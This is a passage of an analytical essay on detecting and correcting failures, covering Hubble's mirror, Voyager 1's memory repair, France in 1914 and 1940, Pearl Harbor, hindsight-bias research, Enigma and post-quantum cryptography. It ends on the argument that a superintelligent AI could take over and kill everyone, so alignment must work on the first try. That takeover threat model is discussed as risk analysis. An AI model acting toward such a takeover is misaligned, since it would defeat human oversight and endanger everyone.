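When NASA launched the Hubble telescope in April 1990, its main mirror had been the wrong shape for years. Astronomy's *Techno-turkey* dates the error to 1981. The mirror's makers had checked its curve with an optical device called a null corrector. A lens in the device was about a millimetre out of position, so they polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong curve. They could have corrected it on the ground at any time before launch, but nobody knew about the error.

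Two months after launch, both of Hubble's cameras showed the same blur, a distortion in which light from different parts of a mirror focuses at different distances. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* explains that the fault therefore had to lie in one or both of the mirrors that fed the cameras. NASA announced the flaw on 27 June and appointed an investigation board on 2 July. The manufacturer had kept the null corrector, and The Harvard Crimson's *NASA Committee Finds Root of Hubble* reported that investigators tested it in August and found the misplaced lens. The board published its full account in November.

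The flaw at first looked "fatal and irreparable", according to a history NASA published. Nobody could polish the mirror again in orbit, but because the investigators knew exactly how it was wrong, engineers could build optics with the opposite error. NASA had designed Hubble for visits by the space shuttle, and in December 1993 astronauts installed a new camera and a set of small mirrors that cancelled the distortion, leaving the flawed mirror in place. By then, astronomers had worked with a seriously impaired telescope for more than three years.

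### Voyager 1: moving code around a dead chip

Voyager 1 was 46 years old and 24 billion kilometres away when its data became unreadable on 14 November 2023. A radio signal took 22½ hours to reach it, and a reply took just as long. But the craft was still receiving commands and sending a steady signal, and the fault appeared to be in the computer that packages data for transmission.

On 1 March 2024 engineers sent a command they called a "poke", which prompted this computer to try different sequences in its software. According to *Interstellar Mission Update* (2024), the reply arrived on 3 March, engineers began decoding it on 7 March, and by 10 March they had recognised a copy of the computer's memory. About 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, and the team traced the problem to a single failed chip. NASA (2024) says a high-energy particle may have hit the chip, or the chip may have worn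 out. The engineers did not need to know which, because they only had to stop using the chip.

No other part of the memory had room for all the affected code. The team divided it into sections, stored them in different places, adjusted them to work together, and corrected every reference to their old locations. NASA had lost the Viking lander through a mistake over memory locations, so this was delicate work. On 18 April, they first moved only the code for engineering data. Two days later they could read the craft's condition for the first time in five months, so they could monitor it while they moved the rest. They sent the next part of the repair on 19 May, and by 13 June all four working instruments were returning data, as JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024) reported.

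### Why two repairs worked

| Spacecraft | Damage occurred | Engineers noticed | Engineers understood | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | 11 or 19 November 1982 | 19 November 1982 | 26 November 1982, in part | None succeeded |
| Mars Observer | 21 August 1993 | Within minutes of the expected signal | Never with certainty | None succeeded |
| Hubble | About 1981 | June 1990 | August 1990 | December 1993, by astronauts |
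| Voyager 1 | By 14 November 2023 | 14 November 2023 | March 2024 | April to June 2024, by radio |

In these three cases, a spacecraft's survival depended more on whether its team could still reach it than on how quickly they understood the fault. The Viking team identified their error within a week or so, but it had damaged the only channel they could use to correct it. The Voyager team needed almost four months, but their craft could still receive commands because the fault garbled only what it sent. The error in Hubble's mirror had gone unnoticed for nine years, yet it did not stop a shuttle from reaching the telescope.

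The successful teams also had better evidence. Hubble's investigators could examine the device that had caused the error, and Voyager's engineers could get a copy of the faulty memory. Mars Observer's investigators had only spare parts and records made before the failure. Even a perfect diagnosis would probably not have saved the spacecraft, but with one, the designers of later missions would have known which of the possible faults to worry about most.

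Time mattered less for Hubble and Voyager because their faults did not get worse while engineers worked on them. Hubble's mirror kept the same wrong curve for three years, which gave engineers time to build optics to match it. On Voyager, one chip had failed, but the rest of the memory remained usable. Mars Observer, however, would have drained its batteries within hours or days if it was spinning.

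The engineers repairing these spacecraft had no opponent. The Viking engineers could calculate where the antenna would turn because no one else was changing its settings in response to their commands, and the Voyager team could spend weeks preparing a change because the fault stayed in the same chip. KataGo's developer lacked this advantage, since researchers could train a new attacker against each repaired network. An opponent in a war can go further and attack the communications that the other side needs to organise a response.

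## War: France in 1914 and 1940, and Pearl Harbor

France misjudged a German attack in 1914 and again in 1940. In 1914, the French army lost the opening battles and retreated almost to Paris, but its commanders worked out what the Germans were doing soon enough to stop them. In 1940, they knew within four days that the Germans had broken through, but France still signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began. Both times the Germans kept moving while the French were trying to understand the attack, so a correct assessment could be out of date before anyone acted on it.

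### 1914: a retreat that left time to understand

When the First World War began, the French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, followed a deployment plan called Plan XVII, which placed most of his armies along the eastern frontier, ready to attack. He expected the Germans to cross a corner of Belgium, but they sent their strongest armies in a wide sweep through the middle of it. His attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes failed, and by 5 September the French had suffered about 329,000 casualties.

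By 25 August Joffre had accepted that his plan had failed. He kept his northern armies retreating and moved troops by rail from the east to a new Sixth Army, which gathered near Amiens and then fell back to Paris. The retreat covered more than 200 kilometres in under two weeks. The French gave up a large part of northern France but moved closer to their reserves, while the German infantry marched further from their supplies.

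On 3 September airmen and cavalry patrols reported that the German First Army had turned south-east and would pass Paris instead of surrounding it. That exposed its flank to the French Sixth Army. Joseph Gallieni, the military governor of Paris, urged an attack, and the next day Joffre ordered one for 6 September. The fighting, known as the First Battle of the Marne, started a day early. As the First Army turned to meet the French, a gap opened between it and the neighbouring German army, and British and French troops advanced into the gap. On 9 September the Germans began to withdraw, which ended their hope of a quick victory.

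Joffre needed about eleven days between accepting his failure and counterattacking. He also needed the German First Army to turn, which exposed the flank he attacked. His victory restored only part of the position, and Germany occupied much of northern France for the next four years.

### What the French expected in 1940

In the Second World War the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium. He was right until 24 February 1940, when the German staff moved the planned main attack south to the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills with the French town of Sedan at its edge. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were to cross the hills, fight their way across the river Meuse and break through behind the armies that Gamelin meant to send into Belgium.

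In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) describes how Gamelin committed himself further north with each version of his plan. In the first, from September 1939, the Allies would advance only to the river Escaut, and much of the French Seventh Army would stay in reserve near Reims, within reach of Sedan. In November he moved the line east to the river Dyle. In March 1940 he decided to send the Seventh Army to Breda in the Netherlands, at the far end of the front. The Second and Ninth Armies, which faced the Ardennes, got weaker divisions because he counted on the terrain to help them.

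The French had considered the possibility of a German attack through the Ardennes. In a 1938 exercise, General Prételat estimated that German armour would take about 60 hours to reach the Meuse, and he was nearly right. His superiors still believed that the hills and the river would give them time to bring up troops. *The Sedan sector in detail*, from Weapons and Warfare, a website that reproduces military histories, suggests that Gamelin, a cautious man, could not imagine the Germans risking most of their armour on such a route. Many German generals also thought the plan irresponsible.

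### From 10 May to the armistice

| Date in 1940 | German forces | French command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Attack the Low Countries and enter the Ardennes | Gamelin sends his best mobile troops into Belgium and the Seventh Army towards Breda |
| 11 May | Push back the cavalry in the Ardennes | General Georges, who commands the north-eastern front, starts sending reserves to the Second Army |
| 12 May | Reach the Meuse and take Sedan | Engineers blow up the bridges, and commanders expect a pause of several days |
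| 13 May | Cross the Meuse at Sedan and near Dinant | Reserves set off for Sedan in the evening |
| 14 May | Bring tanks across and turn most of them west | Georges knows before dawn that the front has broken; a counterattack at Sedan does not start |
| 15 May | Break out from the Meuse; the Dutch surrender | General Giraud takes over the collapsing Ninth Army; Prime Minister Reynaud tells Churchill that the battle is lost |
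| 16 May | Pause to let the infantry catch up | General Billotte orders the armies in Belgium to retreat; officials in Paris burn papers |
| 17 May | Prepare to resume the advance | Colonel de Gaulle attacks at Montcornet but has to withdraw |
| 18 May | Take Saint-Quentin and Cambrai | Commanders realise at about this time that the Germans are making for the Channel |
| 19 May | Close up for the last stage | Gamelin proposes attacks from north and south; General Weygand replaces him that evening |
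| 20 May | Reach the coast beyond Abbeville | The northern armies lose their land route to the rest of France |
| 21 May | Beat off a British attack at Arras | Weygand confers at Ypres; Billotte is fatally injured in a car crash afterwards |
| 22–25 May | Close in on the Channel ports, then halt | Weygand's planned attack from both sides never takes place |
| 26 May–4 June | Take Dunkirk after the evacuation | Allied ships rescue about 338,000 British and French troops |
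| 5–9 June | Attack across the Somme and then the Aisne | About sixty French divisions hold the new line with two British ones |
| 10–14 June | Enter Paris on the 14th; Italy joins the war | The government leaves Paris |
| 16–17 June | Advance deep into France | Reynaud resigns, and Marshal Pétain asks for terms |
| 22 June | Sign the armistice | Sign the armistice, which takes effect on the 25th |

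Georges noticed the danger early but misjudged its direction. According to Weapons and Warfare, he first thought the Germans threatened the right of the Second Army, and moved his reserves to protect it. But the gap opened on the left, where the Second Army joined the Ninth. By the early hours of 14 May he knew the front had broken, but for several more days the French could not tell whether the Germans were heading for Paris or the sea.

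The French still had forces that might have closed the gap. They had at least 3,383 tanks against about 2,445 German ones, and three armoured divisions in reserve with a fourth forming. By the end of 15 May none of the three could fight as a single force. German tanks caught the first while it was refuelling in Belgium. The second was ordered to Charleroi early on 14 May, but received new orders before its tanks had set off. Its tanks and supply vehicles travelled separately, and the Germans drove between them.

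The third joined a corps under General Flavigny, which set out on the evening of 13 May to counterattack near Sedan, according to Weapons and Warfare. According to another history on the site, the corps and its supporting troops made up the one large French counterattack of the campaign and would have heavily outnumbered the single German armoured division guarding the bridgehead. Flavigny postponed the attack and spread his tanks along a defensive line.

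On 16 May, in Paris, Churchill asked Gamelin where the strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin replied that there was none. Gamelin had dozens of divisions elsewhere, many of them on or behind the Maginot Line, but no large mobile force that could reach the gap in time. Most of the Seventh Army was only then on its way back from the north.

### Why the orders came late

French staff officers had prepared for a slower enemy. They assumed the Germans would stop at the Meuse until their heavy artillery arrived, but the Germans used bombers instead and crossed the day after they reached the river. Gamelin, Georges and the general staff worked from three separate headquarters. French orders usually went by telephone or messenger, and most French tanks had no radio. German tanks had radios, and German officers could exploit an opening without asking permission.

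The troops in Belgium suffered from the same delays. In a dispatch printed in The London Gazette (1941), Lord Gort, the British commander, recalls that on 16 May he sent an officer to ask Billotte whether the armies were going to retreat at all. On 17 May he had an order from Billotte to withdraw that night and another from Georges that envisaged waiting. *Withdrawal to the Escaut*, a chapter of Ellis's British official history, *The War in France and Flanders 1939-1940* (1954), describes worse confusion that night. A British corps told its flank guard that the Belgians would hold their line for another day, but the Belgians were about to leave, and the Germans surrounded part of the guard.

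German commanders did not think they had already won. Ellis quotes the 16 May entry in the war diary of Rundstedt's army group, which describes the group's long southern flank as "just an invitation for an enemy attack". Rundstedt held back his tanks while infantry came up to protect the flank. The next day he saw that the French to the south were forming a defensive line, concluded that they were not about to attack, and let the tanks go on.

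The French therefore probably still had time to correct their mistake on 16 May, two days after Georges learned of the breakthrough. They had almost no time left by the 20th, when the Germans reached the sea. In 1914 Joffre gathered a new army while the Germans marched towards him. In 1940 the Germans covered the roughly 240 kilometres from Sedan to the coast in a week, and Gamelin had already sent away the army he needed.

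Shuster concludes that poor planning had doomed the Allies before the first shot, because Gamelin prepared for only one German course of action. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* puts more weight on the high command's surprise at a new kind of warfare. Gamelin's plan explains why he had so few forces near Sedan, but not why Flavigny's tanks never attacked together after reaching the area. Rundstedt's anxiety is also a reason to doubt that the plan alone made defeat certain.

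### What the Maginot Line was for

The Maginot Line was a chain of fortifications that France built along its border with Germany, mainly in the 1930s. It is now a common analogy in arguments about AI and other subjects. Historians point out that its planners wanted the Germans to go round it. The forts would let fewer troops hold the frontier and would push an invasion into Belgium, where France's best divisions could meet it with British and Belgian help, away from French towns and factories. In the popular story, the French built an enormous wall and forgot that the Germans could go round it.

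By that account, the Maginot Line largely worked. The Germans made their main attack elsewhere, and most of the large forts were still holding out when France signed the armistice. France misused the troops that the forts were supposed to free. Gamelin sent the best of them too far north, left others behind the forts, and put weak divisions between these two groups, where the Germans attacked.

A longer wall might have delayed the Germans at Sedan, but so might the mobile reserve near Reims in Gamelin's first plan. He could have restored that reserve with an order at any time before 10 May, but once the Seventh Army was on the road to Breda, restoring it would have taken days he did not have.

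### Decisive for France, but not for the Allies

The breakthrough at Sedan was decisive for the campaign in France. The French army could not recover from the loss of its best troops, and Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast. Reynaud had considered continuing the war from North Africa, so the armistice was still a political choice, but by then nobody could have saved mainland France. The French also could not reverse the occupation alone. It ended in 1944 with an invasion by a much larger alliance, led by the United States, which had not been in the war in 1940.

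The Allies as a whole survived the disaster and won the war five years later. Britain kept its navy and air force, and the evacuation from Dunkirk saved most of its trained army, though not the army's heavy equipment.

The French and American armies both applied the lessons of May quickly. Weygand told his troops on the Somme and the Aisne to turn villages and woods into strongpoints and to keep fighting after tanks had passed them. They resisted much more stubbornly than the troops at Sedan, but there were too few of them. The United States Army, which had only observed the campaign, created a separate Armored Force on 10 July, less than three weeks after the armistice.

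### Pearl Harbor: a surprise that did not decide the war

Shortly before eight on the morning of 7 December 1941, about 350 aircraft from six Japanese carriers began attacking the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Within minutes the base radioed a warning that the raid was no drill. The attack lasted about two hours, and by the afternoon leaders in Washington knew who had carried it out and roughly how much damage it had done. Congress declared war on Japan the next day.

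The Americans understood the attack on Pearl Harbor far too late to prevent the damage. The raid killed about 2,400 Americans and hit all eight battleships in the harbour, sinking four. With the battleships out of action, the United States could do little to hinder Japan's conquests in south-east Asia over the following months.

But the attackers had missed much of what the navy needed to recover. None of the Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers was in port, partly by luck, since bad weather had delayed the return of the *Enterprise*. The fuel tanks and repair yards survived almost untouched, and salvage crews and shipyards returned six of the eight battleships to service. In May 1942 the yard at Pearl Harbor patched up another carrier, the *Yorktown*, in three days. The following week its aircraft helped sink Japanese carriers at the Battle of Midway, where Japan lost four.

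The deaths were irreversible, but the raid was not decisive. Even the loss of all three carriers might not have made it decisive, because the United States had mainland shipyards that Japan could not reach, and they completed more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended. The Americans had months to use what they had learned, while the French had only days.

### Warnings that looked clear afterwards

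Americans quickly understood the attack itself, but they argued for years about why it had surprised them. The warnings looked damning, starting with a September 1941 message, read by American codebreakers, in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. On the morning of the raid, a destroyer sank a submarine near the harbour entrance, and an army radar station detected a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell.

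Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied this evidence in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, which pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of other information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Tokyo had asked its agents about ships in other ports too. The navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines and other targets in south-east Asia, several of which Japan did attack. The officer who heard about the radar contact knew that American bombers were due from California that morning and assumed the radar had detected them.

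She concluded that people can easily sort signals from noise only once they know what happened. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes this passage in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. In a later book chapter, *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that her study strongly influenced the experiments in that paper.

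### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of these groups, that sentence was false. Every student then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

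The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war from groups of 20 students.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made across the events, students who had been told of an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave 5.78 out of 7 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

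Fischhoff acknowledges that a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because people can learn something from an outcome about how such events work. He therefore told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who did not know it. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students at other universities had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. People who judge a commander after his defeat must likewise estimate what someone who did not know the outcome would have expected, and they are likely to overestimate what he could have foreseen.

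Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined. Both failures focus on depression, which is unusual, and their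 results are worded almost identically, so they may share data.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that researchers have found hindsight bias beyond this one design, in many experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. The size of the bias evidently varies with the people and the task. He adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

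This reconstruction makes the warnings about Sedan look less conclusive, but it does not clear the French command of blame. A member of parliament who had inspected the sector called for stronger defences, and General Huntziger of the Second Army replied that nothing there was urgent, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*. On 30 April the French military attaché in Bern correctly reported that the Germans would attack at Sedan between 8 and 10 May.

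But other reports that spring had pointed to the Netherlands, the Maginot Line and Switzerland, and in January the Belgians had captured German plans for an attack through central Belgium. Gamelin had no way to know in April which report to believe, but he could have recognized that and kept the Seventh Army near Reims until he found out.

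## Codebreaking: losses that go unnoticed

In May 1940, the French knew within days that the Germans had broken through. The German navy, by contrast, lost U-boats for years partly because its enemies were reading its radio messages, and it never established this. Its officers investigated the losses repeatedly, but they kept settling on explanations that gave them no reason to stop using the cipher.

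### What the Allies read and how they hid it

German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a portable machine that used turning rotors to replace each letter with another. The sender and receiver needed the same settings, which usually changed every day. German cryptographers expected the enemy to capture a machine sooner or later, and relied on the enormous number of possible settings to keep the messages secret.

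Polish mathematicians had nevertheless been reading Enigma messages for several years before the war. In the summer of 1939 they passed their methods to Britain and France. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, built machines that searched for each day's settings. The codebreakers read air force messages regularly from 1940, and the navy's main key for home waters from June 1941. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Allies eventually obtained several million items of intelligence from the German army, navy, air force, SS, secret service and railways. The Allies failed to break some keys, and read messages in others too late to use them.

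When the British Admiralty learned where U-boats were waiting, it could send a convoy by another route, and the U-boat commanders would blame bad luck when no ships appeared. An attack was harder to explain, so the Allies often flew an aircraft over a supply ship or U-boat first to make the crew think it had found them. They gave the intelligence, known as Ultra, to only a few commanders, who were not to act on it unless the enemy could blame another source. This meant letting some targets escape. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, the Allies did not always follow this rule when they attacked U-boats meeting at sea.

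### The navy's inquiries

| Date | What raised suspicion | What the navy concluded | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | The loss of several ships and U-boats | The cipher was secure | Minor procedures |
| October 1941 | The capture of U-570, and a British submarine at a secret U-boat meeting | The British were not reading current messages | A fourth rotor for U-boats from February 1942 |
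| Early 1943 | Convoys that kept avoiding the U-boats | Radar and French agents were to blame | Nothing of importance |
| August 1943 | Allied forces at every U-boat meeting from 3 to 11 August, and a warning from an agent in Washington | Radar or treason was to blame | Emergency settings |
| March 1944 | The sinking of a submarine and a tanker at a meeting in the Indian Ocean | The enemy might have obtained the settings | Separate settings for individual U-boats |

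Admiral Erhard Maertens, who led the inquiries of 1941 and early 1943, had already defended the cipher in 1940. He listed four things that would all have to go wrong for it to be compromised, such as a crew failing to destroy its papers and the water-soluble ink failing to run. He thought each one unlikely and the combination impossible. But he was mostly estimating the chance that the British had captured the settings, and they could also work them out by calculation.

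In October 1941 he wrote that the enemy could not be reading current messages. On the next page he conceded that it could be if it had captured U-570 with its papers intact, because U-boats carried settings for two or three months ahead. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) records that the inquiry found no problem with the cipher.

Maertens also had to explain why a British submarine had appeared at a meeting of U-boats in the Cape Verde Islands that September. The British had sent it after reading a message arranging the meeting, but it failed to sink any of the U-boats. Maertens could not believe that the British would bungle such a favourable attack if they had been reading the messages. Kasparov reasoned similarly when he doubted that a machine could find a brilliant bishop move and then miss a simple draw.

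By 1943 the navy had a better explanation, which was radar. The Germans had recovered a new short-wave set from a British bomber that came down at Rotterdam, and aircraft were using such sets to surprise U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the navy, wrote in his war diary that radar accounted for all but two or three doubtful cases. Because radar did cause some of the losses, it was easier to believe that it had caused the rest.

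The inquiries had two other weaknesses. Maertens and his deputy, Ludwig Stummel, were responsible for the security of the cipher they were investigating, and no single office had all the evidence. In 1939 the German army had found decrypted German messages in captured Polish files, along with evidence that two mathematics students had received unusually large salaries. Army cryptographers tightened their procedures but doubted that the Poles could have done so much work without special machinery. Meyer found that the navy apparently never heard about the Polish discovery, and that the armed forces' high command never heard about the agent in Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted who could share secrets.

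The Germans therefore only partly failed to detect the codebreaking. Meyer shows that by 1944 they were acting as if the Allies could read Enigma, and had forbidden users to send their most secret information over it. But they suspected that traitors were handing over the settings. They never lost confidence in the cipher teleprinter that carried many of their highest commanders' messages, though the British were reading that traffic too.

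### Changes that did not need a diagnosis

The German navy could shut out British codebreakers without knowing how they were reading its messages, just as engineers could repair Voyager 1 without knowing why its chip had failed. When the navy added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines in February 1942, it shut the codebreakers out for about ten months. Late in the war, it also gave U-boats separate settings, which the Allies broke only for brief periods.

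Meyer lists several improvements the Germans could have made, any one of which could have ended the Allied success. The navy planned to introduce an improved part in 1942 but never did. Another device was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They later ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. In 1944 a young lieutenant named Frowein took only a few months to show that an enemy could recover the settings. The navy then ordered new rotors, but too late. The Germans could have fixed Enigma during most of the war, but replacing thousands of machines was expensive, and few senior officers believed they had to.

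The British had the same problem. German codebreakers read the cipher that protected many Atlantic convoys, and the British replaced it in June 1943 after finding evidence of this in decrypted German messages. After the war, a British naval report, *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers*, used interrogations of German personnel to establish which other systems had failed. The British had discovered their own leak during the war largely because decrypted messages showed them what the Germans knew, and the Germans had no comparable source on the British.

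### Disclosure, and the dispute over its effect

The Allies kept their breaking of Enigma secret for almost thirty years after the war. When they questioned senior German cryptographers in 1945 and 1946, many still insisted that nobody could break it. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, published an account of the early work in 1973, and F. W. Winterbotham, a former British air force officer, described the wartime operation in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Maertens had died in May 1945. Dönitz and Stummel were still alive, but by then the explanation was useful only to historians.

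Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking mattered. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, estimated that it shortened the war by about two years and possibly as many as four. He acknowledged that this leaves open what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the meantime. Since the United States had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945, the higher figures are hard to accept for the war in Europe. Clay Blair, an American naval historian, argued that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain off. If so, codebreaking mattered less to Britain's survival.

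Codebreaking clearly saved many ships in the Atlantic, but the evidence that it decided the war is much weaker. Allied shipping losses rose in 1942 while a fourth Enigma rotor kept the British from reading U-boat messages, but the U-boats had also found poorly protected ships along the American coast. In March 1943 the British were reading most U-boat messages again, yet the convoys still suffered badly. Two months later Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic after the Allies sank about 40 U-boats in a month. Decrypts helped the Allies do this, but so did more escorts, more aircraft and better radar.

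### Why a new cipher cannot protect old messages

If Dönitz had learned in 1943 that the British were reading his messages, he could have changed the cipher and kept his next orders secret. If the orders they had already read were still in force, he could also have limited the damage by cancelling them and moving his U-boats. But he could not have made those orders secret again, because a message permanently loses its secrecy when the enemy reads it, whether or not the sender ever finds out.

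An enemy who cannot read a message today can record it and decrypt it later. In 1943 American codebreakers began work on Soviet telegrams that their government had copied. In December 1946 one codebreaker read a telegram from 1944 that named scientists working on the atomic bomb, and later decrypts helped to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for Moscow. The Soviet Union changed its systems in the late 1940s, but the Americans went on decrypting the old telegrams until 1980. Most secrets lose their value sooner. An Enigma message of 1 May 1945, reproduced by Crypto Museum, could no longer harm anyone when the enthusiast Michael Hörenberg broke it on 20 October 2012.

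Collecting encrypted information to decrypt later matters today because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Post-quantum cryptography consists of methods that should withstand such a computer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

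The mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline into a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch to a new method, and z the number of years before an attacker can break the old one. Some of the data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years and needs 4 years to switch to a new encryption method, and an attacker will be able to break the old one 10 years from now. A record sent just before the switch should stay secret until year 24, but an attacker who kept a copy can read it from year 10, which is 14 years too early. Even if the hospital switched today, an attacker could read anything recorded yesterday for about the last ten of its 20 years. Most estimates of when the old method will be broken have depended on progress in quantum computing, but a mathematical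 discovery can also bring that date forward without warning.

### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

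The NSA and two other US agencies had already announced on 2 December that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but also saw no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The reassurance and the urgency are compatible because large organisations take years to replace their cryptography, and an attacker may be recording their data in the meantime.

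| Who | Planned date for the switch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| United States, most important systems | 2030 for encryption keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| United States, remaining government systems | 2035 |
| Britain, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

The two companies had planned to finish several years later. The American dates come from an executive order of June 2026, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The British timetable did not change. Stored traffic is a good reason to replace encryption keys before signatures, because an attacker can decrypt a recorded message years later, while a forged signature is useful only as long as somebody still trusts that kind of signature.

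The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records that eight large technology companies backed the move to these standards. But days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated, theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the most important of them, though it saw no practical consequences for systems in use.

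Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice, on the grounds that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The German navy had improvements ready but would not pay for them until it was convinced that Enigma had failed.

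Withholding the methods has a downside. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people without solid information are panicking, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also opposes stopping AI companies from doing such research, which he thinks would not work. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI cryptography work and proposed rules for resuming it.

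### If an attacker had found them first

An attacker with the same findings would have had good reason to keep quiet, as the British did. It could have read recorded messages on its own computers without touching anyone's network, so its victims might have noticed nothing. Organisations would have continued to send secrets using the old methods and kept to their old timetables, which Whitehouse thought some had come to regard as optional. A forged signature on a software update might have exposed the attacker, but a careful attacker could have saved forgeries for its most valuable targets. The damage would probably have built up slowly, because the agencies do not think the weaknesses can be widely exploited at present.

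The companies' warning lets people protect their future messages before any known attack, and it came at a convenient time. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI could hardly have become good at finding such weaknesses at a better moment, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

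For data that adversaries have already recorded, even this warning may have come too late. The owners can still replace passwords and change plans that the old messages reveal, but they cannot replace a medical history or an informant's name. The public also cannot be sure that the companies were the first to find the weaknesses. Anyone could have found them, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. No evidence of an earlier attack has been made public, but the German navy also had little recognisable evidence that its codes had been broken.

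## Superintelligent AI: whether earlier failures can teach enough

The losses in chess, spaceflight, war and codebreaking left somebody who could use the lesson, even if only the designers of the next probe or another country's army. Several writers argue that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody. If they are right, people would have to learn everything they needed beforehand, from the failures of weaker AI. Nearly everyone in this debate thinks such failures teach something, but people disagree sharply about whether they teach enough.

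### The argument in six steps

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to cope with earthquakes, poisonous foods and epidemics by trial and error, because these had struck many times and left survivors. Trial and error can't work against a disaster that leaves no survivors, so Bostrom concludes that people must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before one has ever happened.

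Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. The third point on the list is that people must get alignment, the work of giving an AI aims that are safe for humans, right on the "first critical try". In 2025 he and Nate Soares made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He returned to it on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

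1. Some failures leave nobody who could try again.
2. A superintelligence could kill everyone if it tried, so a bad enough mistake in making one safe would be a failure of this kind.
3. People can therefore test their safety methods only on AI that could not kill everyone if the methods failed.
4. The AI that matters will differ from the AI they tested. It will be more capable, and it will be in a position to take over and may know it.
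5. The methods must therefore work the first time anyone relies on them in conditions that nobody could test.
6. Engineers often fail at this even with machines they understand far better than anyone understands AI, so with present methods the attempt will almost certainly fail.

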